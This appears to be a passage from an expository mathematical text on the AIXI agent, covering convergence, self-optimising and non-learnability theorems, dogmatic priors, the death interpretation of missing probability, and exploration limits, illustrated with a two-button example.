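The convergence theorem for sequences carries over with hardly any change. Domination holds for every sequence of actions, so Hutter can treat the actions as "pure spectators" in the proof. For any computable $\mu$ and whatever actions the agent takes,

$$\xi(e_t\mid h_t a_t)-\mu(e_t\mid h_t a_t)\to0\quad\text{with probability 1}$$

Leike's theorem that the agent also learns the value of its own policy follows from comparing two probability distributions over the agent's entire future, one from the mixture and one from the true environment. A value is the average of a quantity between 0 and 1, so the two values differ by at most the largest difference between the probabilities that the distributions give to the same event. If the mixture contains the true environment, this difference goes to zero, however far ahead the agent looks. A weaker predictor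 may learn to forecast only a limited stretch of the future, but its value estimates still converge if the effective horizon is bounded, because rewards beyond the horizon hardly count.

It is tempting to conclude that AIXI must end up acting like an informed agent, meaning one that knows $\mu$ from the start. If $\xi$ approaches $\mu$, then the values computed from $\xi$ should approach those computed from $\mu$, and so should the best action. To see where this goes wrong, write $\pi$ for AIXI's policy and $\pi_\mu^*$ for the informed agent's, and split the gap between them, at the history AIXI has reached, into three parts:

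$$V_\mu^*-V_\mu^\pi=\left(V_\mu^{*}-V_\xi^{\pi_\mu^*}\right)+\left(V_\xi^{\pi_\mu^*}-V_\xi^\pi\right)+\left(V_\xi^\pi-V_\mu^\pi\right)$$

The last bracket is AIXI's error in estimating the value of its own policy, and it goes to zero. The middle bracket is never positive, because no policy has a higher value in the mixture than AIXI's. The first bracket is AIXI's error in estimating the value of the informed agent's policy. AIXI does not follow that policy, so no theorem guarantees that this error shrinks.

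An agent that always presses S in Good shows all three parts. It correctly estimates the value of pressing S as 0.6, so the last bracket is 0. It estimates the value of always pressing T as 0.1, but the true value is 1, so the first bracket is 0.9 and the middle one is $-0.5$. The total gap is 0.4, and it is still 0.4 after a million presses of S. AIXI also gets stuck this way for some priors.

Hutter identified this difficulty in 2003. He also noted a milder one, that a tiny forecast error can reverse the ranking of two actions of nearly equal value, but such a mistake loses almost no value. To address the main difficulty, he defined a class of "uniform" environments, in which the error for actions not taken is at most a constant times the error for the action taken. With a bounded horizon, the average value AIXI loses per step through mistakes in these environments tends to zero. Good is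 not uniform, because when the agent presses S, its error about S is 0 and its error about T is 0.9, and no constant times 0 reaches 0.9. Hutter conceded that relevant environments can fail the condition, but he still expected AIXI to learn every environment that matters for artificial intelligence. He did not prove this or define precisely which environments matter.

Even when an agent does learn, it can take far longer than a predictor. Suppose there are 1,048,576 possible passwords of 20 bits, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for entering the right one and 0 for any other. A predictor that sees the correct password after each wrong forecast could repeat it from the second step on. The agent learns only that its last attempt was wrong. The correct password may be the last one it tries, so in the worst case it fails 1,048,575 times. Hutter concludes that any error bound for agents that depends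 only on the complexity $K$ of the environment must grow like $2^K$, whereas the bound for predicting deterministic sequences grows like $K$. This is not a flaw in AIXI, since no other agent without prior knowledge could do better.

### The self-optimising theorem

The most useful positive result compares the Bayes-optimal agent with other agents. In *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, Hutter calls a policy self-optimising for a class of environments if its average reward approaches the best possible average in every environment in the class as the lifetime $m$ grows. He proves that if any policy is self-optimising for a class, the Bayes-optimal policy for that class is also self-optimising.

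The proof is short. Let $\tilde\pi$ be the policy that is known to succeed, let $\pi^\xi$ be the Bayes-optimal one, and let values here be average rewards over the lifetime. Then

$$w(\mu)\left[V_\mu^*-V_\mu^{\pi^\xi}\right]\le\sum_\nu w(\nu)\left[V_\nu^*-V_\nu^{\pi^\xi}\right]\le\sum_\nu w(\nu)\left[V_\nu^*-V_\nu^{\tilde\pi}\right]$$

The first inequality holds because no term of the sum is negative, so a single term can't exceed the total. The second holds because a policy's value in the mixture is the weighted average of its values in the environments, and $\pi^\xi$ has the highest such average. Every gap on the right goes to zero by assumption, so the sum does too, even if the class is infinite, because a finite number of environments have nearly all the prior weight. Dividing by $w(\mu)$ completes the proof.

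In the button example, the theorem implies that the Bayes-optimal agent must explore if its lifetime $m$ is long enough. Let $\tilde\pi$ try T once and then press the better button. It loses nothing in Good and 0.6 in total in Dull, so the right-hand side is $0.9\times0.6/m=0.54/m$. Good has weight 0.1, so the Bayes-optimal agent can lose at most $5.4/m$ per step there. An agent that never tried T would lose 0.4 per step in Good, which exceeds $5.4/m$ when $m$ is at least 14, so the Bayes-optimal agent must try T for any such lifetime. Direct calculation gives the same threshold, because the expected total reward is $0.64m-0.54$ for trying T and $0.6m$ for always pressing S.

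In this version each lifetime $m$ has its own policy. For a single agent that runs forever, Hutter proves a discounted version, in which the posterior weights replace the prior ones. The last step of the proof divides by the posterior weight of the truth, so the proof has to rule out that this weight tends to zero. The ratio $\xi(h_t)/\mu(h_t)$ is never negative, and its expected next value under the true probabilities is never higher than its present value. By a general theorem about such quantities, the ratio converges to a finite limit with probability 1. The posterior weight of the truth is its prior weight divided by this ratio, so it stays above some positive number.

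To apply the theorem, one has to find a policy that succeeds, but it can be crude. Hutter does this for ergodic Markov decision processes, meaning those in which at least one policy visits every state infinitely often. His crude policy acts at random for about $m^{2/3}$ steps, uses them to estimate the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and then acts as if the estimates were correct. If the lifetime $m$ is a million steps, the random phase takes 10,000 of them, or 1 per cent. Estimates from 10,000 steps also have errors of the order of 1 per cent, apart from constants that depend on the process. The losses from the random phase and from the estimation errors both shrink like $m^{-1/3}$. For a finite class, the Bayes-optimal agent therefore loses at most a constant times $m^{-1/3}$, even though it isn't programmed to start with a random phase.

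Slot machines with unknown odds are a special case. Hutter also lists classification tasks, repeated games, prediction problems and some environments where the agent can't observe the whole state.

The discounted version needs an effective horizon that grows without limit, as with weights $1/k^2$. Geometric discounting fails this condition because its effective horizon is constant. A wasted press of T therefore reduces value by the same amount however old the agent is, so a policy that still has to find out whether T is worth pressing cannot bring its loss down to zero in both Good and Dull.

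The agent of Cohen, Catt and Hutter reaches the optimum in every computable environment if the horizon is bounded, but the self-optimising theorem does not therefore make AIXI optimal as well. The theorem applies only if some policy could take over after the Bayes-optimal agent's own history and do nearly as well as possible from there. Their agent reaches the optimum after histories that it has produced itself, in which it has explored enough. If the Bayes-optimal agent had pressed only S, a policy that took over would still have to test T, and with a bounded horizon the reward lost by testing would never become negligible.

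For the class of all computable environments, the condition fails for a more basic reason. Hutter gives an example of two computable environments in which the first action decides whether every later reward is 1 or 0. The action that leads to rewards of 1 in one environment leads to rewards of 0 in the other, so no policy can do well in both.

The buttons give a less extreme case. Good and Trap look the same until the agent first presses T. Let $w$ be the expected share of the total weight that remains at that moment, with $w=0$ if the agent never presses T. The agent loses $0.6w$ in Trap and at least $0.4(1-w)$ in Good. These amounts are equal at $w=0.4$, where each is 0.24. If the agent starts from a history of S alone, every policy therefore loses at least 0.24 in one of the two environments, even with a growing horizon.

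So the theorem covers Bayes-optimal agents for many restricted classes of environments, but not AIXI, whose class contains every computable environment. It is still strong evidence that Bayesian exploration works when mistakes can be repaired and the agent looks far enough ahead.

### The missing probability

Like Solomonoff's prior, AIXI's mixture includes programs that stop producing output, so its probabilities can add up to less than 1. Nobody can remove these programs and approximate the mixture by running the rest, because no algorithm can determine which programs will keep producing output. The shortfall does little harm in pure prediction, but an agent has to compare actions, and its choice can depend on what it assumes about the missing probability. The usual formula for value multiplies each reward by its probability, so the missing probability counts as a reward of 0.

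In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of the probability that it will die. A policy chooses an action only after receiving a percept, so if no percept comes, the agent never acts again. They prove that every policy keeps the same value if the missing probability is assigned to entering a state that the agent can never leave and where every reward is 0.

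This means that subtracting 1 from every reward can change AIXI's behaviour. Normally the subtraction lowers all values by 1 and leaves the best policy unchanged. Suppose that pressing T ends the interaction and each press of S gives a reward of 0.6. Pressing S forever has value 0.6 and pressing T has value 0, so the agent avoids T. After the subtraction, pressing S forever has value $-0.4$ but pressing T still has value 0, so the agent presses T immediately. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safeguard, so that an agent capable enough to be dangerous would also be capable of shutting itself down. They acknowledge that an agent built to destroy itself would be dangerous in its own right.

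AIXI also can't learn from experience that it is at risk. For example, two environments might be identical except that one ends the interaction with probability 0.01 at every step. If the agent starts with equal weights on both, then after surviving 1,000 steps it puts only about 1/23,000 of their combined weight on the risky one, even if that is the true environment. Only the agent's death could count as evidence for the risky environment, and the agent never observes its own death. Martin and colleagues prove that, on the histories in which AIXI survives, its estimated probability of dying at the next step goes to zero.

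That result is on-policy, like the others. If two environments differ only in whether jumping off a cliff is deadly, and AIXI never jumps, both make the same predictions at every step. Their relative weights therefore never change, and AIXI can go on believing that a jump would kill it.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, know of no strong argument that the missing probability matches any real chance of death, and they think ignorance is an equally natural interpretation. A program that has stopped writing gives no forecast, which is different from forecasting that nothing more will happen. On this view, the mixture $\nu$ determines a set of probability distributions, $C(\nu)$, rather than a single one. The set contains every distribution that gives each event at least the probability that $\nu$ gives it, so the missing probability may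 go to any continuation of the history.

The agent then needs a rule for choosing under a whole set of distributions. Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, a generalisation of the ordinary expected value. For a total discounted reward $f$ that is never negative, it is

$$\int_0^\infty\nu(f\ge b)\,db=\min_{p\in C(\nu)}\mathbb{E}_p[f]$$

so the agent values each policy by its worst case. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and 0 is a possible reward, the worst continuation pays 0 for ever. That gives exactly the standard value, so for ordinary AIXI it makes no difference which interpretation one prefers.

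The death and ignorance interpretations can give different values when 0 is not the lowest reward. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, action 1 gives a reward of 1, and action 2 gives a reward of 2 but has a one-half chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The discount weights are $1/2, 1/4, 1/8$ and so on. If ending means death, always choosing action 1 has value 1 and always choosing action 2 has value only 2/3. If ending means ignorance, the worst that can follow is a reward of 1 at every remaining step, so always choosing action 2 has value 4/3 and becomes the better choice. Under this worst-case valuation, subtracting 1 from every reward also no longer changes the agent's preferences, because the rewards in the worst continuation fall by 1 too.

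Wyeth and Hutter need a rule of this kind because they replace rewards with a general utility function, which assigns a number to each complete history and so has no default value for a history that breaks off. They prove that an agent with such a function has an optimal policy if the function is continuous, meaning roughly that events in the very distant future make very little difference. Without continuity, an optimal policy may not exist. For example, if an agent can collect a single reward of $1-1/t$ at a step $t$ of its choice, and does not discount, waiting one more step is always better.

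The worst-case value also has a computational advantage. If an algorithm can approximate both the utility function and the mixture from below, it can approximate the worst-case value from below too. When rewards can be negative, the standard value under the death interpretation generally can't be approximated this way.

The weak point is the pessimism, since not knowing what comes next is no reason to expect the worst, as Wyeth and Hutter themselves say. The most common alternative is Solomonoff's normalisation, which ignores the programs that have stopped and rescales the remaining forecasts so that they add up to 1. One question Wyeth and Hutter leave open is how to justify some such normalisation philosophically.

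## How a Bayes-optimal agent can stop exploring too soon

With a discount of 0.99, the Bayes-optimal agent in the two-button example tries T at once. With a discount of 0.9 it never does. At that discount, trying T once and then keeping the better button is worth

$$0.1\times1+0.9\times(0.9\times0.6)=0.1+0.9\times0.54=0.586$$

while always pressing S is worth 0.6, so the agent presses S. Since that teaches it nothing about T, it makes the same comparison at every later step and presses S for ever. If the true environment is Good, it loses 0.4 at every step and never finds out.

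Compared with an agent that knows its environment, the Bayes-optimal agent expects to lose 0.04 by never testing and 0.054 by testing, so never testing is the correct choice given its beliefs.

If $p$ is the probability of Good and $\gamma$ the discount, a test is worthwhile when $p+(1-p)\,0.6\gamma$ exceeds 0.6, which means

$$p>\frac{0.6\,(1-\gamma)}{1-0.6\,\gamma}$$

The break-even probability is 0.130 at a discount factor of 0.9 and 0.0148 at 0.99. A more patient agent tests possibilities that are less likely, but under geometric discounting it always ignores some.

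A growing horizon removes this limit in the example. With the weights $1/(k(k+1))$, the current step has a share of $1/(t+1)$ of the remaining weight, so a wasted press matters less as $t$ grows. Under the basic prior, the agent presses S for the first 24 steps and then tries T at step 25 or 26, which are equally good. With a smaller probability of Good, it would wait longer but still eventually try T, as the self-optimising theorem implies.

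### Rothschild's shop

Economists knew this effect, usually called incomplete learning, long before anyone had defined AIXI. In 1974 Michael Rothschild described a shop that can charge one of two prices and doesn't know how likely customers are to buy at either, which makes its choice a two-armed bandit problem. He showed that if the shop discounts the future and acts optimally on its beliefs, it ends up charging only one of the prices, and with positive probability that price is the less profitable one. Two shops with the same customers and the same initial beliefs can settle permanently on different prices.

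Unlike the agent above, the shop may well try both prices first. To get the same effect with the buttons, suppose that T in Good gives a reward of 1 only 80 per cent of the time, and that the agent starts with even odds on Good and Dull. At a discount of 0.9, testing is now worth 0.652, so the agent presses T. A reward of 1 rules out Dull, and the agent stays with T. A reward of 0 lowers the probability of Good to one sixth, which is below this version's break-even probability of about 0.268, so the agent returns to S permanently. In Good, it therefore has a one in five chance of abandoning the better button after a single press. At a discount of 0.99, it gives up only if its first three presses of T all give 0, which happens in Good 0.8 per cent of the time.

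Exploration can also end because the agent tested too early. An example in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) uses a discount of 0.9 and a prior that can be adapted to the two buttons. With probability 1/2, T never gives reward, and with probability $\frac{1}{2(i+1)(i+2)}$ it starts to give reward at step $i$, counting from 0. These weights make exploration worthwhile early on. But once a press of T at step $n$ has given no reward, the probability that T will ever give any is only $1/(n+3)$, which is 1/103 for a press at step 100. With the rewards of the two-button example and a discount of 0.9, a single failed press at step 5 or later ends exploration. With a discount of 0.99, a single failed press at step 65 or later does so. In either case, the agent never finds out if T starts to give reward afterwards.

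### Orseau's theorem

In all these cases one could blame the particular prior or the short horizon. Laurent Orseau proved that neither is essential, first in 2010 and again in a journal paper, Orseau (2013), *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions*. Take any class that contains all computable deterministic environments, any prior that gives each of them positive weight, and any Bayes-optimal policy $\pi$. Then the class contains an environment $\nu$ for which, from some step $t_0$ on,

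$$V_\nu^*(h_t)-V_\nu^\pi(h_t)=\tfrac12\quad\text{with probability 1}$$

Because the gap stays at one half, AIXI is not asymptotically optimal in the strong sense, in the weak sense or in mean, whichever universal machine defines its prior.

Leike gives a short proof that starts from an environment $\mu$, which resembles Dull but has a much larger penalty for exploring. Pressing S gives a reward of 1/2. Pressing T at step $t$ gives no reward for the next $H_t(1/t)$ steps, which is the effective horizon at tolerance $1/t$, and then the agent can choose again. At a discount of 0.9, the agent goes without reward for 22 steps if it presses T at step 10, and for 66 steps if it presses T at step 1,000.

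Suppose that the agent presses T infinitely often in $\mu$. Whenever it does so, its true value is at most $1/t$, because it gets nothing within the horizon and whatever comes later has at most $1/t$ of the weight. On-policy estimates converge to the truth, so the agent's own estimate of its prospects must also go to zero at those steps. But it can't fall that far. The environment $\mu$ is deterministic and has predicted every percept correctly, so its posterior weight is never below its prior weight $w(\mu)$. The agent could also press S for ever, which is worth 1/2 in $\mu$. Hence

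$$V_\xi^*(h_t)\;\ge\;w(\mu\mid h_t)\,V_\mu^*(h_t)\;\ge\;\frac{w(\mu)}{2}$$

This contradicts the assumption, so after some step $t_0$ the agent never presses T again. Now let $\nu$ be identical to $\mu$ except that, after $t_0$, every press of T gives a reward of 1. The agent receives the same percepts in $\nu$ as in $\mu$, so it makes the same choices. It keeps receiving 1/2 per step, although pressing T would give 1. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect".

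The proof gives little information about when exploration stops. If the agent's estimates were already exact, it would press T at step $t$ only if $1/t\ge w(\mu)/2$, so its last press would come no later than step $2/w(\mu)$. That is step 2,048 for a weight of $2^{-10}$ and about step two billion for $2^{-30}$. Real estimates take time to converge, so the last press may come even later.

The proof requires the punishment to last a whole horizon. If pressing T lost the agent only one step of reward, its value at a discount of 0.9 would still be 0.45 just before the press, which would not contradict the lower bound $w(\mu)/2$. For the same reason, a growing horizon no longer helps. It solved the problem for the agent choosing between Good and Dull because a test there loses only one step of reward, which eventually becomes negligible. In $\mu$, the length of the punishment is set by the agent's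 discount function, so a test always loses nearly all the reward the agent cares about.

### Dogmatic priors

An agent could satisfy Orseau's theorem and still explore for a billion steps before it stops. Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that it might not explore at all. For any computable policy $\pi$, however foolish, they construct a universal prior under which AIXI follows $\pi$ because it expects any deviation to be disastrous.

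In the version of the construction in Leike's thesis, every environment $\nu$ has a punishing twin. The twin behaves exactly like $\nu$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$, and from the first deviation on, it gives a reward of 0 for ever. A computer that can simulate $\nu$ and $\pi$ can simulate the twin, so the twin is already in the class. Now move a share $1-\varepsilon$ of each environment's weight to its twin. If $\rho$ is the mixture of all the twins, the new mixture is

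$$\xi'=\varepsilon\,\xi+(1-\varepsilon)\,\rho$$

It is still universal, because every environment keeps at least a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its old weight.

As long as the agent follows $\pi$, the two parts of this mixture make the same predictions, so no evidence can ever favour one over the other. If the agent deviates, $\rho$ promises it nothing and $\xi$ at most 1, which makes a deviation worth at most $\varepsilon$. If it continues with $\pi$, both parts promise what the original mixture promised, $V_\xi^\pi(h)$. The action that $\pi$ prescribes is therefore the only optimal one after every history $h$ that is consistent with $\pi$ and satisfies

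$$V_\xi^\pi(h)>\varepsilon$$

The value in this condition is the value under the original mixture, given the history so far. AIXI deviates from $\pi$ only if it expects $\pi$ to yield almost no reward from then on, so it has little to lose by deviating.

For the policy of always pressing S, the punishing twin of Good is Trap, and so is the punishing twin of Dull. The theorem allows for deviations worth as much as 1, so to be certain of holding the agent to S it would move more than 40 per cent of every environment's weight. Far less is enough here. At a discount of 0.99, move a probability of $x$ from Dull to Trap. Trying T is then worth

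$$0.1\times1+(0.9-x)\times0.594$$

which falls below 0.6 once $x$ is greater than 0.058. So moving about 6 per cent of the prior ends exploration before it starts, even though the probability of Good is still 0.1. A million presses of S change nothing, since all three environments agree about S. Patience hardly helps either. As the discount approaches 1, the break-even share for Trap rises only to 0.067, because falling into the trap costs 0.6 of value at any horizon.

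The same construction can make AIXI fail at tasks that look easy. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for each bit of a sequence that it predicts correctly, and $\pi$ gets every third bit right. The value of $\pi$ is about 1/3, well above a small $\varepsilon$, so with a prior that is dogmatic about $\pi$, AIXI also gets only a third of the bits right, fewer than the half it would expect from random guessing. Leike and Hutter point out that AIXI does succeed at this task if its horizon is a single step. Just before a bit that $\pi$ will get wrong, the value of $\pi$ over one step is close to 0, so the condition fails and the prospect of losing all later rewards no longer keeps AIXI on $\pi$. With longer horizons, a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI on any arm of a bandit, or in any loop of a Markov decision process, whose average reward is above zero.

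Hutter's positive result for ergodic Markov decision processes still holds, because it covers only agents that have a growing horizon and whose environment class contains only those processes. AIXI's prior can make it act as if there might be a trap even in an environment that has none.

Leike and Hutter also describe an "indifference prior" for agents with a finite lifetime of $m$ steps. Their machine reads $m$ extra bits at the start of every program, and each bit determines whether the machine swaps the two actions at one step. Because the bits are random, S and T have the same prospects at every step, and every policy is Bayes-optimal.

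### Two criteria that stop discriminating

Before these results, there were two other grounds for calling AIXI optimal. Hutter knew that no agent can match the error bounds of pure prediction, so he looked for weaker standards. One was Pareto optimality, which AIXI satisfies. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment of the class and strictly better in at least one.

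In a small class of environments, Pareto optimality excludes some bad policies. If the class contains only Good and Dull, and the discount is 0.9, always pressing T is worth 1 in Good and 0 in Dull. Trying T once and keeping the better button is worth 1 and 0.54, so it dominates. But Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. If a rival dominated a policy $\pi$, there would be a first history after which the two chose different actions. Some computable environment reproduces that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever after $\pi$'s action and 0 forever after any other. $\pi$ does better than the rival in that environment, so the rival does not dominate it. For example, always pressing T beats trying it once in an environment that gives 0 for the first press of T, then 1 forever after a second press and 0 forever after any other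 action. These environments need only finitely many internal states, so excluding more complex ones from the class would not restore the criterion.

The other ground was a measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007. Informally, it measures how well an agent achieves goals in a wide range of environments. Formally, it is the weighted average of a policy's values at the start:

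$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\nu}w(\nu)\,V_\nu^\pi=V_\xi^\pi$$

This is the value of the policy in the mixture, so the agent that is Bayes-optimal for the prior $w$ gets the highest score by definition. "Balanced Pareto optimality", a stricter standard that Hutter also proposed, is equivalent to getting the highest score.

The measure depends on the weights, as the two buttons show:

| Discount | Good | Dull | Trap | Score for always pressing S | Score for trying T once |
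|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.600 | 0.586 |
| 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.600 | 0.635 |
| 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.84 | 0.06 | 0.600 | 0.599 |

The scores differ little here, but in the full class the reversal can be almost complete. Leike and Hutter prove that for any universal mixture used as the test, an AIXI based on some other universal mixture scores arbitrarily close to the lowest possible. One can also keep the agent and change the test, giving nearly all the weight to an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to rewards of 0 forever and any other first action leads to rewards of 1. AIXI then scores close to 0, and an agent that starts differently scores close to 1. Conversely, every computable policy, including doing nothing, scores close to the maximum on some universal test.

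The choice of machine can do much more harm here than in prediction. The dogmatic mixture with $\varepsilon=0.01$ still gives every sequence of percepts at least a hundredth of its original probability, so a forecaster who adopts it loses at most 6.64 bits in total. An agent that adopts it can lose almost all the available reward for as long as it runs. Leike and Hutter conclude that no invariance theorem can exist for AIXI and that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, though they allow that it may still be a gold standard.

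### Does Bayes-optimality settle the question?

Not everyone thinks these results count against AIXI. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) treat it as the theoretical upper limit of machine intelligence. They write that AIXI solves the trade-off between exploration and exploitation "automatically, or rather, implicitly". They call AIXI optimal in the sense that it is Bayes-optimal under the universal prior, not that it does best in every environment. Orseau and Hutter co-wrote the paper, so the disagreement can hardly be about whether the theorems are true.

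A defender of this position can reply to Orseau's theorem that the environment in which an agent fails depends on the agent, because the change has to come after that agent's last test and the environment's program has to specify when. If that environment has a weight of $2^{-40}$, a loss of 1/2 there lowers the agent's average value by about half a trillionth. An agent that kept testing to guard against every such environment would lose reward in all the others. On this view, stopping is correct, and asymptotic optimality is the wrong standard because an agent has to meet it in every environment in the class, however improbable.

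The argument is sound, but it depends entirely on the weights. An agent stops exploring when the expected gain from a test is smaller than the expected loss, and this can happen while it knows almost nothing about the alternatives. Genewein and colleagues are therefore not quite right that AIXI naturally stops exploring once it is sufficiently certain about the environment. At a discount of 0.9, the agent in the two-button example never explores, and it gives Good a probability of 0.1 forever. It is certain only about what happens when it presses S.

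Leike draws the opposite conclusion from the same mathematics. A Bayesian agent that discounts the future must start collecting rewards early, when it knows little and relies mostly on its prior. If the prior discourages exploration, the agent keeps that bias indefinitely. The same objection came up in a forum discussion of *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, when one participant asked why the paper hadn't simply recommended Bayes-optimality. The reply was that one can say very little about how much a Bayesian reasoner will explore or learn, because "it all depends on its prior", and almost every policy is Bayes-optimal for some universal prior.

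Leike's side has the better argument here. Bayes-optimality fully specifies how to act on given beliefs, and it may well be the right way to act on them. But we can't tell whether an agent explores enough from the fact that it is Bayes-optimal for some universal prior, since that is very nearly true of an agent that never explores. The standard is informative only if we also have a reason to accept the prior. Asymptotic optimality needs no such reason, but it requires an agent to try even actions that it believes are probably disastrous.

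### Are natural priors this bad?

Nobody would deliberately choose a dogmatic prior. Leike and Hutter say that the machines in their proofs should be considered unnatural. A machine chosen for its simplicity might well produce an agent that explores sensibly, but no one has proved that it would or would not. Orseau's result does apply to natural priors, but it does not establish how much the agent explores before it stops.

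One could try to exclude bad machines by requiring that a natural machine and an ordinary one can simulate each other with short interpreters. This works against the indifference prior, whose machine needs $m$ extra bits to run ordinary programs, or a million bits for a lifetime of a million steps. It works poorly against dogmatic priors. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the dogmatic machine needs only 7 extra bits to run ordinary programs, and the interpreter that lets an ordinary machine simulate the dogmatic one has to contain little out of the ordinary besides a description of $\pi$. Someone also still has to choose the ordinary machine. Markus Müller tried to avoid that choice in 2010. He imagined machines simulating one another at random, with shorter interpreters more likely, and looked for a stable long-run distribution over machines, but no such distribution exists.

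Symmetry is another natural requirement. Legg and Joel Veness suggested priors under which an agent that acts at random scores exactly 1/2. One way to get such a prior is to give each environment the same weight as its mirror image, in which a reward of $r$ becomes $1-r$. An agent with this prior can still have a one-sided fear of the unknown. In the mirror image of Trap, S gives a reward of 0.4 and pressing T leads to rewards of 1 forever. The first press of S gives a reward of 0.6, which rules out the mirror image but not Trap.

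The description of an environment that punishes every departure from $\pi$ has to contain $\pi$, so on a natural machine the prior can strongly discourage departures only from simple policies. But always pressing the same button is a very simple policy, so such a prior can still stop the agent from trying the other buttons.

Genewein and colleagues concede that the choice of machine may matter in practice, and suggest that training a predictor on as much data from interesting sources as possible may be the remedy. That could help if the data include what happened when somebody else pressed T. The agent's own record doesn't help, however long it is. A participant in another forum thread, *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid*, seems to have had this in mind when doubting that an agent could update away from such a prior during training. Another suggestion in that thread was that even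 if no prior is correct for everyone, there may be a right one for a particular person, which could somehow be extracted and built into the agent, but nobody there explained how to extract it.

Such a method would have to be very precise. Suppose the probability of Good is still 0.1 and the discount is still 0.99, and that Trap's program is longer than Dull's because it has to describe the lasting damage. If it is 4 bits longer, Trap gets about 5.3 per cent of the prior and the agent tries T. If it is 3 bits longer, Trap gets 10 per cent and the agent never tries T. Interpreters between ordinary programming languages are much longer than a few bits, so switching between two natural-looking machines could easily change whether the agent should ever try T.

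## The limits of what any agent can guarantee

The obvious remedy for an agent that stops exploring too soon is a rule that keeps it exploring forever. Lattimore and Hutter asked how much any such rule could achieve. They considered every deterministic policy, Bayesian or not. Such a policy picks one definite action after each history, and it need not be computable. Their environment class contains all deterministic computable environments, so the difficulties that follow are not caused by noise.

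Their negative theorem has three parts:

1. For a computable discount function, no policy is strongly asymptotically optimal.
2. No computable policy is even weakly asymptotically optimal.
3. With the discount weights $1/(k(k+1))$, no policy at all is weakly asymptotically optimal.

### Why strong optimality fails

Let $\mu$ be a version of Dull in which pressing S gives a reward of 1/2 and pressing T gives 0. A run of consecutive presses of T is "long" if it accounts for more than a quarter of the discount weight that remains when it starts. A long run has at least 3 presses at a discount factor of 0.9, and at least 29 at 0.99.

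Just before a long run, the agent's value in $\mu$ is at most $\frac34\times\frac12=\frac38$, while the best possible value is $\frac12$. If the agent makes long runs infinitely often, the gap is at least $\frac18$ infinitely often, so the agent fails the strong test in $\mu$. An agent that passes must therefore stop making long runs after some step $t_0$.

Now let $\nu$ be an environment that is identical to $\mu$ up to $t_0$. After that, a long run of T unlocks a reward: the last press of the run pays 1, and so does every later press of T. The agent makes no more long runs, so it sees the same percepts in $\nu$ as in $\mu$, makes the same choices and never gets more than 1/2 per step. If it pressed T without stopping instead, it would go unrewarded for at most a quarter of the remaining weight and then receive 1 for ever, which is worth at least 3/4. Hence

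$$V_\nu^*(h_t)-V_\nu^\pi(h_t)\ge\tfrac34-\tfrac12=\tfrac14\quad\text{for every } t\ge t_0$$

The program for $\nu$ must contain the number $t_0$ and a way to compute how long a run must be to count as long, which is why the theorem assumes a computable discount function. The program doesn't have to contain the policy, so the theorem also applies to incomputable policies. Lattimore and Hutter think the theorem probably fails for some incomputable discount functions, but they expect those functions to be pathological.

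Orseau's proof about AIXI also changes the environment after the agent's last test. But he had to use the agent's beliefs to show that a last test exists, whereas here the agent must stop testing to meet the standard. The proof here counts runs of presses because single presses don't always lower the value much. At a discount of 0.9, each press of T in $\mu$ lowers the value by 0.05 however late it comes, so a strongly optimal agent would eventually have to stop pressing T altogether. With a growing horizon, a single press eventually lowers the value by almost nothing, so the agent can keep making single presses forever, but a long run always lowers it by at least 1/8.

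### An agent that explores in bursts

Weak optimality allows an agent to explore forever. Lattimore and Hutter chose it as the weakest standard of this kind that still makes sense, and they found an agent that meets it under geometric discounting.

The agent has a list of all the environments in the class. The list can be in any order, but the natural one puts the shortest programs first. Most of the time the agent follows the optimal policy for the first environment on the list that agrees with the whole history. If the shortest programs come first, this is the simplest environment that agrees with the history. At step $n$ the agent starts a burst of exploration with probability $1/n$. The burst lasts about $\ln n$ steps, during which the agent flips a coin to choose between S and T.

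A burst begins at step $t$ with probability $1/t$. It lasts 7 steps if it begins at step 1,000 and 14 if it begins at step one million. Because the sum $1+\frac12+\frac13+\cdots$ is infinite, the bursts continue forever with probability 1, but they become very rare. The agent can expect about 14 of them in its first million steps, taking up about 100 steps in total.

Suppose Dull comes before Good on the list. In Good, the agent presses S until a burst makes it try T, which rules out Dull, and from then on it presses T except during bursts. In Dull, it presses T on about half of the 100 exploring steps, so it loses about 30 units of reward over the first million steps. Even if Trap were moved to the top of the list, the agent could still rule it out, because the bursts happen whatever the agent believes. A prior that keeps AIXI from ever trying T therefore would not stop this agent from trying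 it. But this also means that in Trap the agent will press T sooner or later, and with probability 1/2 it does so at the first step. Weak optimality does not account for this damage, a defect that Lattimore and Hutter consider unavoidable when an environment has traps.

The proof that the agent is weakly optimal starts from the agent's model, the environment whose optimal policy it is currently following. An environment refuted by the history stays refuted, and the true environment $\mu$ is never refuted. The agent therefore only moves down its list of environments and can't move past $\mu$, so after finitely many changes it settles on some model $\nu$.

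This final model need not be true, but it can't be badly wrong very often. If $\nu$ overestimates the achievable reward, the agent follows the policy that is optimal for $\nu$, fails to get the predicted reward and rejects $\nu$. Lattimore and Hutter's lemma on this point overlooks that case, but the agent's ordinary behaviour handles it. If $\nu$ underestimates the achievable reward, as Dull does when the truth is Good, following that policy may never expose the error. The best policy for $\mu$ would expose it within an effective horizon of $h$ steps, and a burst of coin flips reproduces those $h$ actions with probability $2^{-h}$. Under geometric discounting $h$ does not grow, so this probability stays the same. If the model were badly wrong for a lasting share of the time, infinitely many bursts would begin at such moments, and with probability 1 one of them would reproduce the right actions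 and refute the model. That contradicts the assumption that the agent has settled on $\nu$.

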